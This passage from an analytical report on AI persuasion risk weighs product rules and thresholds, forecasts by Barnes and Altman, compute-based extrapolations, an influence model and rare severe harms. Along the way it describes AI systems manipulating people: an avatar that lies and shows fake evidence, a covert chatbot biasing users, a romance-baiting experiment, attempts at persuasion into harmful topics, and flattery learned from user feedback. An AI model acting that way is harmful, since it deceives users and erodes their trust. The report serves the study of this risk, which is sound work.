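Product rules also suit the way the harm seems to arise. The damage a persuasive model does depends heavily on who uses it and how many people it reaches, and companies can monitor both once the model is in use. If harm builds gradually, there should be time to respond.

However, a product rule works only while the company controls the product, so it does nothing once someone downloads an open model or steals a closed one. It also doesn't stop a company from using its own unreleased model to influence customers or politicians. Google's threshold only partly helps, because the safeguards it requires against misuse apply to external releases but not to internal use.

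The other advantage of a threshold is that someone has to measure a model's ability to persuade before release. A company that relies on monitoring will learn that a model is unusually persuasive only after people have used it to persuade others, and monitoring may miss the influence operations most worth catching because they look like ordinary conversation. Early testing would also need only a few hundred participants to detect a sudden jump in persuasiveness.

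The evidence for measuring persuasion is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold. Nobody knows how large an effect in a ten-minute experiment would correspond to severe harm in the real world, so any threshold would be partly arbitrary. That uncertainty is a reason to keep persuasion as a research category, as Mowshowitz suggested, and to publish results from experiments with human participants for each major model. If OpenAI had done so since April 2025, there would now be a year and a half of comparable data on whether its models were becoming more persuasive.

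## Do the trends support forecasts of manipulation risk from future models?

Without a series of comparable results, people forecasting how persuasive future models will be have to rely on judgement or extrapolate from older experiments. They have done both, though they weren't all forecasting the same thing.

### The forecasts

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an analysis that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, described three systems that would be persuasive enough to worry about:

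- A charismatic avatar talks to someone who knows that it may lie and show them fake evidence. About half the time, the person ends up trusting it more than other sources, at least for the next few days.
- A companion bot spends some months with its users. About half of them form an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- An assistant gives such good everyday advice that about half of its users expect it to be more reliable than their friends. They let it filter much of the information they receive.

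Barnes gave reasons to think that these systems would be possible within 5 to 10 years, between 2026 and 2031. Barnes's probabilities are for a narrower claim, that about $100 million of extra effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning. They are 15% for the avatar and 30% for each of the other two, and Barnes called them "very made-up numbers".

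The assistant scenario looks closest to coming true. In the interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive said users consistently reported ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company. But people can trust ChatGPT more than a search engine without trusting it more than their friends. The probabilities also depend on which ability models gain first. If models learn to plan over months very soon, the forecast could fail even though they had become more persuasive.

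Altman made the best-known prediction in a post on 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes. He expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, but the post gave no date, probability or definition. By the 2025 interview, he was more worried about an accident, in which the whole world talks to one model and it subtly convinces people of something that nobody intended. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade.

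The forecast with the clearest basis in data comes from the 2025 political experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues extended their fitted line and estimated that models with 10 times the compute of the frontier models of the time would be 1.59 percentage points more persuasive, and models with 100 times the compute 3.19 points more. They expected larger gains from new post-training. Nobody has tested the two estimates directly. A test would require larger models with known compute and the same post-training as the smaller ones.

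In the same paper, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that if information is what persuades people, AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. Their 2026 contest against champion debaters confirmed that it could, at least in typed conversation.

### What counts as superhuman

Altman's prediction has already come true under some definitions of "superhuman" and not under others.

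| Meaning of "superhuman" | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Better than ordinary people in typed conversation | Yes, by 8.2 pp |
| Better than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation | Yes, by 4 to 6 pp |
| Better than champion debaters at their own writing speed and length | No, a tie |
| Rated above 95% of human replies, OpenAI's former standard | No, 80% to 90% in early 2025 |
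| Better than the best people at several kinds of persuasion | Not shown |
| Able to win most people's trust over other sources, as Barnes described | Not tested |

The fifth meaning is close to Linch's top tier, which requires AI to be meaningfully better than people like Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at face-to-face political conversation. An experiment with typed chats about ten policies can't show that an AI has reached that tier.

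A campaign that wants to replace its paid texters needs only the first two. But people who worry about superhuman persuasion usually imagine something stronger, such as an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. When AI beat the champion debaters, it moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with their 8. If people are hard to persuade, a system could be more persuasive than any human and still not be very powerful.

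The second half of the prediction is harder to judge. AI was ahead of experts in typed conversation by May 2026, but whether that was "well before" general superhuman intelligence depends on how people define such intelligence and when it arrives.

### Turning the fitted line into a yearly rate

The extrapolation by Hackenburg and colleagues has no dates, because it doesn't say when anyone will use 10 or 100 times the compute. One way to add dates is to count improvements in algorithms as if they were extra compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Among models that shared the same algorithms and data, capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At the frontier, better algorithms added 0.297 units a year with compute held fixed.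 The equivalent yearly increase in compute is therefore:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If this sixfold gain made models as much more persuasive as six times the compute would, the increase would be:

1.59 × log₁₀(6) = 1.59 × 0.78 ≈ 1.2 pp a year

At this rate, better algorithms alone would match the effect of 10 times the compute in about 15 months and 100 times in about 31 months. Whether the trends support forecasts of manipulation risk depends on which of the 2025 slopes applies.

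| Models behind the slope | Slope (pp per tenfold compute) | Gain (pp a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) |
| Ten open models with the same post-training | 1.83 | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Seven models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | 0.2 (−0.9 to 1.4) |

The last row covers the kind of model that most people use, and there the data are consistent with no gain at all.

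These intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the sixfold figure, for which Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. With the slope held at 1.59, that range alone gives results from 0 to 2.7 percentage points a year.

Developers have also been adding real compute. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year from all causes, equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26. At that rate, the effect would grow by 2.3 pp a year, and an effect of 10 pp would double in a bit over four years, compared with about eight years at 1.2 pp a year.

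### Why the yearly rate is unreliable

The calculation assumes that better algorithms increase a model's persuasiveness as much as more compute does, but the 2025 experiments provide little evidence for this. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the compute of open models as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which doesn't account for the quality of the training text.

Compute alone can miss large differences in persuasiveness. Two of the study's models, Qwen1.5-32B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had almost the same compute and identical post-training, but the Qwen model moved opinion by 7.4 percentage points and the Llama model by 5.2. Some of this gap may be chance, but it is larger than the gain the trend line predicts from ten times the compute.

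The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to produce responses that earn a reward. Developers use it to teach models to reason through problems, write code and act as assistants. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises the same problem with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use loss in setting limits on AI development. Loss is more informative than a count of operations because it reflects better data and algorithms in the main run, but it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

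That omission can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored 137, below o3.

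It isn't clear that this kind of progress makes a model more persuasive. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5 on the same capability measure, well above GPT-4o, yet OpenAI's tests of rated arguments showed no clear difference between the two models. Those tests were too coarse to rule out an improvement, but training a model to solve maths problems may do little to help it persuade people. In that case the extrapolation would be too high, though it could be far too low if developers aimed the same training at persuasion.

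Progress hasn't been steady either. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration earlier, to April 2024, and finds that the best capability score has since risen almost twice as fast as in the two years before.

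A more recent change looks larger. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithm of their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. If gains in persuasiveness sped up by the same factor, they would be almost 9 pp a year instead of 1.2. There is no particular reason to expect that, partly because OpenAI measured the error on its own computer code. But under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes, about 80 people per model would be enough to detect such a large rise.

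Compute has also become a poor guide to which models are most advanced. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed more than four times as much for Grok-3, a model from early 2025. On their trend line, a model with 10²⁶ operations would have an effect of 9.3 pp and Grok-3 one of 10.4 pp. A forecast from compute alone would therefore have rated many of Anthropic's 2026 models as slightly less persuasive than Grok-3. But Claude Opus 4.6, probably one of those models, was the best performer in the contest with human experts.

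Forecasts of when general capability will improve can't yet be converted into percentage points of persuasion, because nobody has measured how much of that progress carries over to persuasion in recent models. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a capability score of about 4.4 by October 2028, which would exceed the best models of late 2025 by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

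### How much influence would a more persuasive model have?

Even a correct forecast of the persuasive effect would not be a forecast of influence on a country. A simple model needs four inputs:

lasting impact = people reached × share who engage × immediate effect × share retained

Suppose a campaign in a country of 50 million voters texts 10 million of them. Two percent have a real conversation with its chatbot, which is close to the reply rate one American campaign got. The conversation moves them by 10 percentage points, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. The total is 10,000,000 × 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 800,000 points of opinion change, or 0.016 points each when averaged over all 50 million voters.

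In the next table, one input changes at a time and the other three stay at their starting values. The results are the average shift per voter, in percentage points.

| Input | Start | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 1 million | 0.0016 | 50 million | 0.08 |
| Share who engage | 2% | 1% | 0.008 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Immediate effect | 10 pp | 5 pp | 0.008 | 16 pp | 0.026 |
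| Share retained | 40% | 15% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.04 |

The 16 pp is about the largest effect that any combination of model, prompt and training achieved in the 2025 experiments. The 15% is roughly the share of the AI's effect that remained in the expert contest after a median of ten months. The 100% applies to someone who votes straight after the conversation. The 50% would be unrealistic for unsolicited texts but not for an assistant that people already use.

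Reach and engagement matter most because they could plausibly vary by a factor of 50, while the immediate effect varies by a factor of about three. A hundredfold increase in compute, if it added 3.19 percentage points, would raise the campaign's impact by 32%. Increasing the share of people who engage from 2% to 2.6% would raise it by about as much.

The inputs aren't independent, however. A company could engage far more people by building persuasion into a popular assistant, but the effect on each person would probably be much smaller. Kalla's covert chatbot shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.85 percentage points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Across 10 million users, that would still add up to 8.5 million points of opinion change, ten times the campaign's total.

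The effect Kalla measured could also be zero, in which case the total would be zero too. The estimate for the most worrying case, a biased assistant with millions of users, therefore depends on an effect too small for the best available experiment to distinguish from zero.

The formula also doesn't account for opponents. If two parties use equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of their influence cancels out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

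### Reasons to expect a plateau

One argument for a plateau is that someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can't move up by 20 points. In the expert contest, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 pp among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 pp among those whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues think a lack of room to move up may explain some of this difference. But about half of those who talked to the AI still didn't support its position afterwards, so the top of the scale won't stop a better model from persuading more of them.

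Reading speed may be a more serious limit. If the AI won because it made more claims, it will need to make even more to improve, and people will have to read them. In the second experiment of the contest, the AI wrote about 6.5 replies of 294 words each, or about 1,900 words in total, with about 37 claims. Adults typically read around 240 words a minute, so the replies alone would take about eight minutes to read.

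Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. If the effect follows the logarithm of the number of claims, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the same length per claim, the text would be almost 6,000 words long and take 25 minutes to read. Few people would read that much outside a paid study. A better model could choose stronger claims instead of more claims, but experiments have not yet shown how much that would help.

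Another argument is that people resist persuasion on things that matter to them. Barnes reasoned that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, since those who were easy to exploit would have done badly. Barnes also noted that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite enormous efforts to persuade them.

The experiments partly support this argument. Chatbots moved voters much less in the 2024 American presidential race than before the Canadian and Polish elections. In the expert contest, the AI's lead over humans was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 pp at the 25th). But people who initially disagreed with a policy moved by 15 points on average in the 2025 experiments. People seem to resist persuasion strongly on a few questions they have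 thought about for years and fairly weakly on most others.

The fading of persuasive effects also limits AI persuasion, but it doesn't give human persuaders an advantage. At the follow-up to the expert contest, 1.9 percentage points of the AI's effect remained, compared with 0.4 points of the humans' effect, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Reasons to expect a jump

Training models to persuade has the best experimental support of any route to a jump in persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI and report their opinions. At that rate, 56,283 ten-minute chats would cost less than $190,000.

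A well-funded developer could collect far more data and might get a much larger gain, but the same method added less than a point to commercial models. A change of mind is also a worse training signal than a solved maths problem. Barnes notes that what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and that data on lasting changes is harder to get.

Developers could produce a more persuasive model without trying to. Barnes warned that training on simple customer feedback would teach systems to tell people what they want to hear. The newer GPT-4o's gain in persuasiveness was presumably unintended.

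The evidence on long relationships is more limited and mixed. Barnes thought that AI's influence might end up more like an opinionated spouse's than a political advert's, because personal attention has always been scarce and AI makes it plentiful. In the romance-baiting experiment, 22 people came to trust an AI more than a human partner within a week. Kalla's chatbot had very little effect over eight weeks with each user, but it was an assistant promoting one policy, not a companion that people cared about. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

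An AI agent could also choose whom to persuade. In experiments, agents have compiled accurate dossiers cheaply, and personalised phishing emails have received more clicks than generic ones. These experiments don't show that an agent can identify the people most likely to change their minds. In the impact model, perfect targeting would let the campaign contact only the 200,000 people who were going to engage, instead of 10 million. Its influence would stay the same unless it used the savings to find more such people. Targeting is therefore likely to help fraudsters, who need only a few victims, more than parties that need millions of votes.

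There are arguments for the most dramatic scenario, in which many AI systems push a person the same way at once, but no experiment has tested it at that scale. The accident that worries Altman would need less coordination. If a million people consult the same model, its biases shift them all in the same direction, whereas many of the biases of a million human advisers would cancel out. Even a shift of half a point could therefore matter.

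On current evidence, the average effect of a conversation looks more likely to rise gradually than to plateau completely or jump suddenly. Experiments support the arguments for a plateau more directly than those for a jump. But the arguments for a jump mostly concern things that researchers have not yet tried, so the lack of evidence for them is less reassuring than it may seem.

### Rare but severe harm

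We can learn little from this evidence about harms that happen to one person in ten thousand. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, and the speaker describes understanding of the causal links as "still quite immature". Another FAR.AI publication, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, argues that even a low success rate matters when the subject is a serious crime. An attempt that seems to fail in a test might also work on the kind of vulnerable person the researchers didn't recruit.

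Even very large experiments can miss such harm. If a study of n people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, at 95% confidence. The 2025 political experiments included 42,357 different people. If the researchers had checked all of them for some severe harm and found none, the rate could still be as high as about 0.007%. Altman said in October 2025 that 10% of the world, or roughly 800 million people, used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 57,000 of them would be harmed. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it may not hold for people who confide in a chatbot for months, which is probably riskier than a short chat about railway policy.

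In the same Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman spoke of "a few basis points" of people who are close to losing their grip on reality. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so three basis points of ChatGPT's users would be 240,000 people. Altman thinks OpenAI can protect people in clear cases like these. Whether it does will depend mostly on safeguards and on how the model responds to someone in distress. A study of average opinion change would not measure either of these.

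Barnes was mainly concerned with a different severe harm, in which persuasive AI helps aggressive ideologies spread and become entrenched, perhaps leading to stable authoritarian rule. Barnes guessed that this threat was about a tenth as large as that of misaligned AI seeking power, but that perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes caused by such AI would involve persuasion across society. The experiments on opinion provide almost no evidence about either number.

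Average persuasiveness and severe harm could even move in opposite directions. A new model might argue more persuasively about tax policy and also be better at refusing to encourage a delusion. Total harm also depends on the number of users. If safeguards halved the risk to each user while the number of users tripled, 50% more people would be harmed.
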